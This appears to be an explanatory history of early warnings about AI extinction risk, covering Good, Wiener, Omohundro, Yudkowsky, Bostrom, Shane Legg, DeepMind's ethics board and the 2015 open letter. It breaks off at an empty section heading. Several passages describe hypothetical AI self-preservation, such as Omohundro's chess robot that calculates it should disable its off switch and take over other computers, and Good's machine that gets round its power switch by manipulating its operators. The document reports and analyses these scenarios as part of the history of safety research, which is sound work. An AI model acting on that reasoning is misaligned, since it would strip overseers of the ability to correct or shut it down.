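# Early AI-risk concern among AI developers, from the first extinction warnings to the GPT-2 staged release

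## What was the argument that AI could end humanity, and who made it first?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess or writing prose. For almost as long as the field has existed, a few people have warned that such machines could take control and humanity could die out. Most of them were mathematicians, philosophers or novelists. From about 2010, founders of companies that meant to build these machines also gave the warning, first at DeepMind, a laboratory in London, and then at OpenAI, which opened in San Francisco in December 2015. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because people might misuse it.

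An AI developer is someone who founds, leads or does research at an organisation that builds AI systems. This excludes outside philosophers, even influential ones, as well as campaigners and commentators. The danger discussed here is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future.

### The argument, step by step

The argument begins with the claim that machines may one day exceed human ability. Researchers call a system that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one far more capable than any human a superintelligence. Much of the case for expecting either rests on hardware. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, electronic switches are millions of times faster, and evolution produced the brain without a plan. These points don't show that anyone knows how to write the software.

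The next step in the argument is self-improvement. Its classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought that it would "unquestionably" follow.

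That word is too strong. Suppose the first redesign adds a gain *g*, and each later redesign adds *r* times the previous gain. If *r* is below 1, the total gain never exceeds *g*/(1 − *r*), which is only twice the first gain when *r* is one half. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Good's reasoning shows that a loop can exist, but not whether *r* is below 1. The rest of the argument can hold even if the loop is slow, though a fast loop would leave people much less time to notice a mistake.

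The third and least intuitive step concerns goals. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and to keep anyone from switching it off. He started from a theorem in economics about utility functions, which give each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. The theorem holds that an agent can lose resources for nothing unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some such function. In a talk in Memphis in March 2008, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles without ever being better off. A system able to rewrite itself has reason to remove such flaws. It also has reason to protect its utility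 function, since a later version with a different goal would do badly by the current goal.

Omohundro's own example was a chess-playing robot. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it will ever win. It will win 10,000 if it runs for its full working life, but there is a 1 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off for good tonight, before it has won any. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.99 × 10,000 = 9,900 wins. If it spends five games' worth of time disabling the switch, it can expect 9,995, so it disables the switch. Playing on a second computer would raise the total again, whoever owned that computer. These figures are invented, but the result hardly depends on them, because the robot's utility doesn't include its owner's wishes or anyone's safety.

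The last step of the argument extends the danger to all of humanity. People depend on land, energy and matter that a system with a different goal could use. If the system is capable enough to win the resulting contest, people may die as a side effect of a goal as trivial as playing chess, without any malice on the system's part. Omohundro thought ordinary barriers would not be enough, because a system clever enough to be dangerous would treat them as problems to solve.

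No real chess program does any of this. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University blog, argued that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside its search space. The program compares board positions, and none of them includes its power cable. This is right about chess programs, and Omohundro invited the objection by saying that his conclusion covered every system discussed at the Memphis conference. But he was talking about what such systems would become once they were powerful enough to model the effects of their actions on the world. Once the switch is part of the model, the sum above applies. It is still an open question whether anyone will build systems that pursue a fixed goal across the whole world in this way, and whether their builders can write a goal that includes what people care about. Omohundro thought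 builders could write such a goal if they took great care. He concluded by calling for careful design and did not predict doom.

### Who said it first

Nobody came up with the whole argument at once, and the idea that machines could wipe out humanity is older than the computer. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, posted on the web forum LessWrong as lukeprog (2012), starts with the English writer Samuel Butler. In 1863, Butler called for war to the death against machines before they could supplant us. In Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, robots wipe out nearly the whole human race.

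Turing (1951) gave an early warning from within computing in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but he did not say that people would die out.

Good warned of human extinction before the famous paper, in a December 1958 lecture at an IBM laboratory in New York State. IBM printed the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Near the end, Good imagined people setting a machine that cost perhaps $100 million to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow. Whether it led to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving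 human beings. A single paragraph covers self-improvement, extinction and the choice of goal, and lukeprog's timeline lists no earlier mention of extinction by a computing researcher.

Good concluded that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. His 1965 paper went further and opened with the claim that "the survival of man" depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the paper's best-known sentence, he called such a machine the last invention that man need ever make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that quotations often drop the condition that follows, which is that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. By 1970 Good was asking for an association to study the matter.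 He also explained that a power switch would not solve the problem, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

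Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, approached the problem of goals differently. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, began with programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them, so he argued that they were already no longer fully under their maker's control. He worried most about speed, because a machine may finish acting before its operators understand what it is doing and realize they should switch it off. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. In another, a machine trained on war games wins on points at the cost of national survival.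 He wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His warning is in some ways more robust than Good's because it doesn't require a machine cleverer than a person.

One of the forerunners, the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec, did work on the technology he feared. He wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", yet argued that humanity had little choice but to develop them quickly, because only a more capable civilisation could survive dangers such as plagues and asteroids. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, gave the idea a date and a lasting name, the singularity. Vinge told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the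 human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought Good had not followed his own idea through to its most disturbing consequences, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

### From building AI to warning about it

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer barely out of his teens, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build the machine Vinge had described, and to do it soon. Within a few years he had concluded that a self-improving system would not be kind just because it was intelligent, and that someone first had to work out how to make it kind. By the time Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's stated aim was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It later became the Machine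 Intelligence Research Institute.

The change was only partial. As late as 2011, Yudkowsky held that self-improving AI was the best means to a good future, and he hoped to build it once the theory was ready. But the theory was far from ready. He wanted a system that could rewrite itself and provably keep its goals, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, was an obstacle. It implies that a consistent proof system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness, so a machine that relied only on proofs would have trouble confirming that a successor with the same reasoning was reliable. The institute is therefore hard to classify as either a developer or a commentator, because it intended to build AI but mostly produced arguments.

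Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who worked at Oxford, was never an AI developer. He and Yudkowsky had both taken part in the Extropians mailing list, launched in 1991, where, according to lukeprog, many of the ideas in their later writings first appeared. In 2002 Bostrom defined the category of existential risk and listed badly programmed superintelligence in it, alongside nuclear war and engineered disease. His 2003 paper gave the still-repeated example of a superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and converts the Earth into paperclip factories. In 2012 he set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its final goals are independent of each other. The thesis opposes views such as Mark Waser's, who had argued in 2008 that highly intelligent behaviour naturally tends toward ethics. If that were so, a superintelligence with the wrong goal would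 correct it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the case to a wide public.

### Loss of control and misuse

Everything so far concerns loss-of-control risk, which is harm from an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot correct. The chess robot is an example, because the harm comes from the machine even though its owner means none. Misuse risk is harm from people who use a working AI system for bad ends, as when a forger has a text-writing program produce fake news and the program does what he wants.

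The remedies differ as well. Keeping a program secret may stop the forger. It does little about the robot, which first endangers the laboratory that runs it, though secrecy might slow down a rival who would otherwise copy the design. The two dangers can also overlap, as in Wiener's war machine, which generals deploy on purpose and which then pursues the wrong sort of victory. But warning of extinction is different from warning of fake news, and this difference is central to the story of GPT-2. A developer can hold back a program for fear of forgers without calling it a threat to the species.

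### Why most researchers paid no attention

Few professional AI researchers worked on this risk in the 2000s. There is little evidence about why, and much of it comes from people who felt ignored. Omohundro (2016) recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that he had expected colleagues to agree that there was an issue and start designing safe systems, but some listeners stood up red in the face and screamed at him. Yudkowsky blamed career incentives, arguing that a researcher who wants another publication within three months will not pick a problem that may yield nothing.

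Those accounts are partisan, and researchers had better reasons for neglecting the danger than the accounts suggest. Earlier forecasts about AI had failed. In 1959 Good predicted a useful artificial brain in about 20 years, within a factor of one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. When the century ended, the programs that could beat the world chess champion could do nothing else. Researchers who were still struggling to get a robot through a doorway must have seen the dangers of superintelligence as a question for a later generation, and the people raising it mostly did so on mailing lists and at small conferences. Still, the field did not ignore the danger entirely. By 2010 its standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, included a speculation by Marvin Minsky,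 one of the founders of AI research, that a machine set to prove a famous mathematical conjecture might consume the Earth to build more computers. Shane Legg, a young researcher who would soon help found DeepMind, also took the danger seriously by then.

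## When did the founders of an AI laboratory first say so?

Legg wrote about the danger two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis at the University of Lugano in Switzerland, Legg (2008) complained that the subject was "almost taboo" among researchers and argued that scientists could study it, even if only in theory for now.

Most of the thesis is mathematics. Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Legg used the same idea to measure intelligence, which he took to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For an agent π, the measure is

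Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so an environment that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much. The formula does not measure whether the agent's goals are good for people.

In the last few pages, Legg asked whether building intelligent machines was a good idea. He wrote that if there was ever to be "something approaching absolute power", a superintelligent machine would come close, since by definition it could achieve a vast range of goals. He argued that nobody could be sure every approach to building one would fail, though he did not claim that anyone would succeed. People who waited until success looked very likely, he wrote, would have left it too late to think the issues through. He thought careful preparation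 might avert disaster and even bring an age of prosperity. He mentioned "some kind of a nightmare scenario" but not extinction. He also quoted Good's sentence about the last invention but left out the condition about docility.

### Why someone afraid of AGI would build it

Legg shared much of Yudkowsky's fear but rejected his plan to finish a theory of Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals reliably serve people, before building anything powerful. In comments on Yudkowsky's blog posts from about the time of the thesis, Legg objected that people who worked on the theory without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also thought somebody else would build the first AGI before the theory was finished. Most AI researchers he talked to about AGI safety thought the idea was nuts, including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If one of them was going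 to switch on such a machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because nobody had considered safety. His aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

This gives a person who fears AGI a reason to build it. But the argument holds only if the careful group finishes first and does not speed up the race by joining it. Legg could not establish either assumption.

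On 31 October 2009, Legg told about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London how AI could become dangerous in the early 2020s. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last of his 43 slides, which set out the scenario. Legg supposed that by then desktop computers would perform a million billion operations a second, AI researchers would have powerful algorithms for layered neural networks, and neuroscientists would have a fairly good understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results, which would give them access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops, but there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI. A nearly human-level program could then become dangerous simply by moving to bigger hardware, without rewriting itself.

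### The company and its first backers

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and then a computer game designer. The two founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. In 2023, TIME described their mission as solving intelligence by developing AGI and using it to solve humanity's problems.

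Some of the early money came from people the founders had met through the circle around the Singularity Institute, including Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype. Thiel had spoken at the institute's 2007 conference, and Legg had named him in the thesis as a sign that serious people were starting to take an interest.

Tallinn was at least as worried as Legg. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript of a phone call they had that May, when Holden Karnofsky was evaluating the Singularity Institute as a possible recipient of donations. Tallinn put the probability "of us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits and compared his state of mind to that of someone with a terminal disease. He said that AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem, and that he knew of only two to five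 safety-conscious research groups. He wanted many more such groups, commercial or not, which may help explain why he invested in an AI company despite these fears.

Karnofsky replied that designing safety tools so early was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI laboratory Anthropic a decade later, was on the call and was sceptical too. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to what actually happened. When Tallinn spoke of defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off.

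People outside this circle found the warnings easy to dismiss. In August 2011, Tallinn told a physics conference in Copenhagen that superhuman AI might wipe out humanity. A physicist in the audience responded with a blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). She thought AI would take much longer to develop than Tallinn believed, and she did not really see why the end of humanity should bother her if something more intelligent took over.

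### What Legg said in 2011

Legg gave the plainest warning the same year, when Alexander Kruel, a contributor to LessWrong, emailed questions about AI risk to some three dozen people, most of them researchers, and posted their answers. Kruel introduced Legg as a computer scientist who had worked on AIXI with Hutter, and did not mention DeepMind, the company Legg had founded to build AGI.

Kruel first asked when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, assuming that no global catastrophe stopped progress. Legg gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. In a 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had arrived at the 2028 date around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, so that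 anyone who found algorithms able to exploit them would benefit. He also expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a system on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he thought this would eventually lead to AGI. In December 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving the forecast unchanged. He still stood by 2028 in the interview with Patel, while noting that he had given it only a 50 per cent chance.

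In his second question, Kruel asked Legg for the probability of "negative" and "extremely negative" consequences of badly done AI, defining the first as human extinction and the second as human suffering. Legg said that the answer depended a lot on definitions. He thought that eventually "human extinction will probably occur", and that technology would likely play a part. But he saw a big difference between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this."

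Legg's "probably" therefore has no deadline, and over a million years, the longer of his two timescales, it is a very weak claim. If the chance of extinction from all causes were only one in ten thousand per century, the chance of surviving all ten thousand centuries would be 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. Extinction would then be the more likely outcome, at 63 per cent, even though the people alive in any given century would face very little risk.

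The range of 5 to 50 per cent is much more alarming, but Kruel had asked only about AI that was badly done. Legg's reply doesn't make clear whether his range assumes this. If it does, and there is an even chance that the builders get it wrong and no such danger from a well-built system, the overall risk is 2.5 to 25 per cent, which is still high.

Journalists found the interview in January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind. Bosker (2014) wrote about it for the Huffington Post in *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction*. A digest of the article, NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* (2014), quotes the sentence about extinction without the one that follows, and calls it an "ominous prediction" more fitting for a ranting survivalist. A Business Insider article, *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears About The Power Of Artificial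 Intelligence*, cut the quotation at the same place and said Legg thought his own team's advances could finish off the human race. Without the omitted sentence, Legg's remark about the very long run reads as a prediction about his company. Business Insider wrote about Legg again three years later, and the version preserved in NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* restores the sentence about a million years. It still omits the range of 5 to 50 per cent, the only part of his answer that put a number on the danger from AI.

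The press was more accurate about Legg's remark that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He did say this, but he was ranking risks rather than giving a probability. Kruel had asked him which existential risk would do the most harm to his long-term goals if nobody did anything to reduce it. Legg ranked an engineered disease a close second, and added that he knew little about diseases.

Elsewhere in the interview he was more cautious than the headlines suggested. He expected the people who understood the first human-level AGI to scale it up themselves, and thought the machine was likely to improve itself only after that. Self-improvement might go very fast, or it might be impossible because each addition of computing power brought a smaller gain in intelligence, in which case Good's explosion would stall. When asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before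 building AGI, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody yet understood what they were trying to make safe. He thought the work needed much more money, but that the larger obstacle was cultural, and that the study of AGI risk would remain on the fringe until people expected to see AGI in their own lifetimes. He also worried that once they did, large companies or governments might start to "secretly panic", which could lead to an arms race.

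### How unusual he was

Kruel put much the same questions to Michael Littman, a Rutgers University professor who had worked in academic AI for almost 25 years. Littman worked on reinforcement learning, the training of programs by reward, also a subject of Legg's thesis. His answers in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* were very different from Legg's.

| | Legg | Littman |
|--|--|--|
| Even odds of human-level AI | 2028 | 2062 |
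| Extinction from badly done AI | 5–50%, within about a year of human-level AI | "epsilon", or next to nothing |
| Public awareness of the risk | Too low | "Hypersensitive" |
| Greatest danger from science | AI, then engineered disease | High-energy physics experiments, then biological agents |

Littman was partly reacting to his audiences. After every demonstration of a learning robot, however harmless, somebody asked whether it was the first step toward Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. But he also doubted that a machine could make itself more intelligent just by examining itself, because intelligence involves trying things out in the world and seeing what works, which takes time. He gave a human-level machine a 1 per cent chance of becoming massively superhuman within five years. His argument is a serious objection to a fast intelligence explosion, but it is weaker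 against Legg's account, in which a team of people does the first round of improvement and can run as many experiments as it likes.

Neither Legg nor Littman wanted to wait for a proof that AI would be friendly. Legg thought it was too early for one, and Littman thought one was impossible, remarking that humans aren't provably friendly either, despite people's thousands of years of practice at negotiating with each other. One professor's views can't represent a whole field, and Littman said that such surveys revealed more about the researchers' state of mind than about the future. Still, his answers are consistent with what Legg said about the colleagues who thought AGI safety was nuts.

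### Was he the first?

Legg has a good claim to be the first laboratory founder to warn of extinction, unless Yudkowsky's institute counts as a laboratory, in which case Yudkowsky was first. Yudkowsky founded it to build superhuman AI ten years before DeepMind was founded, and in the blog comments Legg treated it as one of many small groups around the world doing AI research. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky asked whether a superhuman AI would benefit the world or harm it. He recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that for some time after acknowledging the problem he did not emotionally believe that he could fail, like a teenager who won't wear a seat belt, but that had changed well before 2011.

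A 2010 essay by Ben Goertzel also complicates the claim. Goertzel had run companies that aimed at AGI, and had been Legg's boss at one of them. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he distinguished the modest statement that AGI is a potential existential risk from the institute's much stronger view that an AGI built without a provably friendly design would probably move rapidly beyond human control. He was attacking the stronger view, so the essay is hardly a warning, but it shows that a founder was discussing the modest one in public a year before Legg's interview.

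Legg did something neither of them had done when he publicly gave a figure for the chance of extinction while helping to run a company that was trying to build AGI. That company later became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. His thesis and Halloween talk came before he was a founder.

### Inside DeepMind

Legg told TIME that in job interviews he would often talk to applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose, to "see how they react to it". Many people found such ideas "completely bonkers", and he wanted to know whether a candidate was comfortable thinking beyond the state of the art. He was therefore testing for open-mindedness at least as much as warning of danger. Lila Ibrahim, who later became DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future.

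Legg found it harder to get anyone to work on the problem. He told Patel that DeepMind made its first safety hire in "2013 or so", and that this person, who had already published on AGI safety, would only agree to work on it part-time because he feared that dropping his other research would hurt his career. Legg also said that DeepMind, as "the first AGI company", had always had an AGI safety group, but for the first three years or so that group can't have included anyone hired for the purpose. When Patel asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for the speed of progress, Legg said it was hard to judge. He thought the company had sped up progress, perhaps only a little, and had made AGI safety more respectable.

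Hassabis was far less outspoken than Legg. At the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference he talked about how neuroscience could guide the building of AGI, and DeepMind's stated mission focused on AGI's benefits. None of his remarks from these years has been repeated as often as Legg's. He may still have been concerned, since DeepMind was small and secretive, and he and his co-founders made its next move on safety together.

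### The ethics board

Google bought DeepMind on 26 January 2014 for between $400 million and $500 million, according to press reports. Efrati (2014) reported the same day, in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* for the technology news site The Information, that the deal included a board to oversee the ethics of the work. According to SlashGear's summary of that report, *Google's acquisition of AI startup DeepMind reportedly leads to ethics board plans*, two sources familiar with the deal said that DeepMind had pushed for the board and that it would decide what Google could and could not do with the technology.

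An ethics board was an extraordinary thing for a start-up to ask of a buyer. But the job the sources described had more to do with misuse than with loss of control. Forbidding Google to put DeepMind's programs into weapons, for instance, would not make it any safer to build an AGI in the first place. The Huffington Post conflated the two dangers in a headline about saving humanity from extinction. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, the philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what had worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on a board. They could not tell whether the board was a basic precaution or a desperate last resort. On LessWrong, *Google may be trying to take over the world* asked whether anybody had spoken politely to Google about "not killing all humans by sheer accident".

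There is very little evidence that the board did anything. The Guardian reported in 2017 that it had asked Google and DeepMind about the board many times in three years and had received one answer on the record. DeepMind would not say who the members were or what they discussed. The one answer came from Hassabis in January 2016, at a press conference about AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he said, adding that it was an internal board dealing with confidential matters. He gave no example of anything it had decided, but if he was right, the board had at least met by then, two years after the sale.

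## Why did the warnings become public in 2014 and 2015?

Few people outside AI had heard of Legg's 2011 interview until Google paid several hundred million dollars for his company. The price was a sign that AI had begun to work. For decades researchers had struggled to get good results from neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that adjust their connections as they train on examples. From about 2010, large datasets and cheap processors made for video games allowed researchers to train much better networks. This method is called deep learning. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said that getting a machine to describe an image would take another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports that a month later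 Google announced a network that had captioned a photograph "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top".

Success of this kind made an old argument harder to dismiss. In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, gathered colleagues at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term effects of their work. Most of them doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who helped run the meeting, told Khatchadourian that the mood was "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Deep learning showed that their field could move much faster than they expected, though it did not prove them wrong about the explosion.

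### A difficult book and some famous readers

The first of the celebrity warnings, *Stephen Hawking*, appeared in The Independent in May 2014 and took a Johnny Depp film about a superintelligent computer as its starting point. The headline named only Hawking, but he wrote the article with Stuart Russell, the textbook writer, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They said the world was preparing for AI roughly as if aliens had announced that they would arrive in a few decades and people had simply replied that they would leave the lights on. They also distinguished misuse from loss of control, writing that the effects of AI depended in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

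The article was part of a campaign. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (Moss, 2014). The four authors named the centre as one of the few places where anyone did serious research on the subject. They also named the Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run group in Boston led by Tegmark.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Khatchadourian thought its contribution was to make ideas that had grown up on mailing lists respectable by applying the methods of analytic philosophy to them, though he did not think the book deeply original. Bostrom gave most weight to what he called the control problem, ensuring that a superintelligent machine does what people want, and he feared that solving it would take longer than building AI. He also argued that people might not notice the danger in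 time. Researchers might work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the least intelligent of humans. But the brains of a dull person and a genius are almost identical, so the step from one to the other could be very short, and there might be no cause for alarm until just before it. Bostrom was less certain than many of his readers, and wrote that many of the book's points were probably wrong, though he said in an endnote that he didn't know which ones.

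Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a best-seller, and Bill Gates recommended it. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October he spoke at an MIT aerospace symposium, where an audience member asked if he planned to enter the field of AI. According to Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage*, he replied that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, that he was increasingly inclined to favour national and perhaps international oversight, and that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and he then had trouble concentrating for several minutes.

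Musk did not answer the question about his plans, but he had already invested in AI. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* mentions his stake in Vicarious, an AI start-up, and Silicon UK reported him as saying that he invested to keep "an eye on what's going on" rather than for profit. He did not become an AI developer until fourteen months later, when he helped to found OpenAI.

Hawking's best-known remark came in an interview that December, after a question about the new software he used to speak. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself faster and faster while people were limited by slow biological evolution. He was repeating Good's argument and offered no new evidence for it. The BBC also interviewed an AI developer, Rollo Carpenter,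 who had created the chat program Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades and thought people would stay in charge for "a decently long time". He too said that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help, ignore or conceivably destroy them, but he was betting that it would help.

### What the open letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute opened a three-day conference in Puerto Rico on 2 January 2015. About 70 researchers attended, along with Musk and Tallinn. The organisers invited no reporters so that people could speak freely. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights between AI researchers and people working on AI safety.

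The institute published an open letter on 11 January. The signatories included Legg, Hassabis and Suleyman of DeepMind; Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning; and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who left for OpenAI at the end of the year. More AI developers signed the letter than had signed any earlier statement about the safety of their work.

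The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was very mild. The signatories observed that AI was progressing steadily, hoped it might help end disease and poverty, and thought it important to gain these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger" or "extinction". An AI institute called it "rather modest" in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015).

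Some press coverage misrepresented the open letter. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, Statt (2015) told readers of the technology site CNET that a "sociopathic supercomputer" able to enslave mankind was still decades away, but that experts were already working to prevent the worst outcomes. The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong in a different way, because the signatories had asked for more research and had pledged nothing. The headline from the news agency AFP, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), was accurate.

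Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused reporters of lying and quoted two people involved with the institute's letter on what they had meant. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, said they had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people. Selman said that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about systems that reached an ordinary goal by an unexpected route, such as a mortgage company's program that broke privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data.

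The headlines had some basis. The institute described its purpose as reducing existential risks, and it had attached a longer research document, drafted by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark with advice from Hassabis among others, which listed the intelligence explosion as a subject for study. A few days later Musk talked on video about scenarios in which civilisation never recovers, and the Popular Science writer added a note admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. CNET had described the fears of some of the organisers fairly well, but wrongly attributed them to everyone who signed.

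It is hard to tell how many signatories shared these concerns. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator Karnofsky had co-founded, argued that the uncertainty was worrying either way. If the signatories meant to support work on loss of control, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they didn't, they had signed without commenting on a question they were well placed to examine, so they had probably not examined it. The second argument is unfair to the signatories. The letter never mentioned superintelligence, so a researcher could read it carefully, agree with every sentence and still think superintelligence was a fantasy.

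### Ten million dollars

On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, citing the letter as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the announcement, which Robohub carried as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). The Christian Science Monitor reported the donation under the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

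The gift was large only by comparison with what had been there before. GiveWell found that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a budget of about $1 million in 2013 and that Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute took in $1,237,557 in 2014. The other organisations it listed were too new to have figures. Together the two institutes had roughly half of one per cent of what Google was reported to have paid for DeepMind. IBM, meanwhile, had committed more than a billion dollars to Watson, the system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

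More than 300 groups applied for the money, requesting nearly $100 million, about ten times what Musk had given. The institute chose 37 projects, with some additional funding from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making body linked to GiveWell. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, one of the 37 received $136,000 to study how people could keep meaningful control of AI weapons. Another $1.5 million, about £1 million, went to a joint centre for Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that this grant would let Bostrom's institute become the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human machines.

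Because the letter was broad, the grants could go to economists and lawyers as well as to people who worried about extinction. Bostrom told Khatchadourian he feared that nearer problems such as privacy, unemployment and weapons would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", though he saw value in building ties with the people who worked on them.

### Sam Altman's two posts

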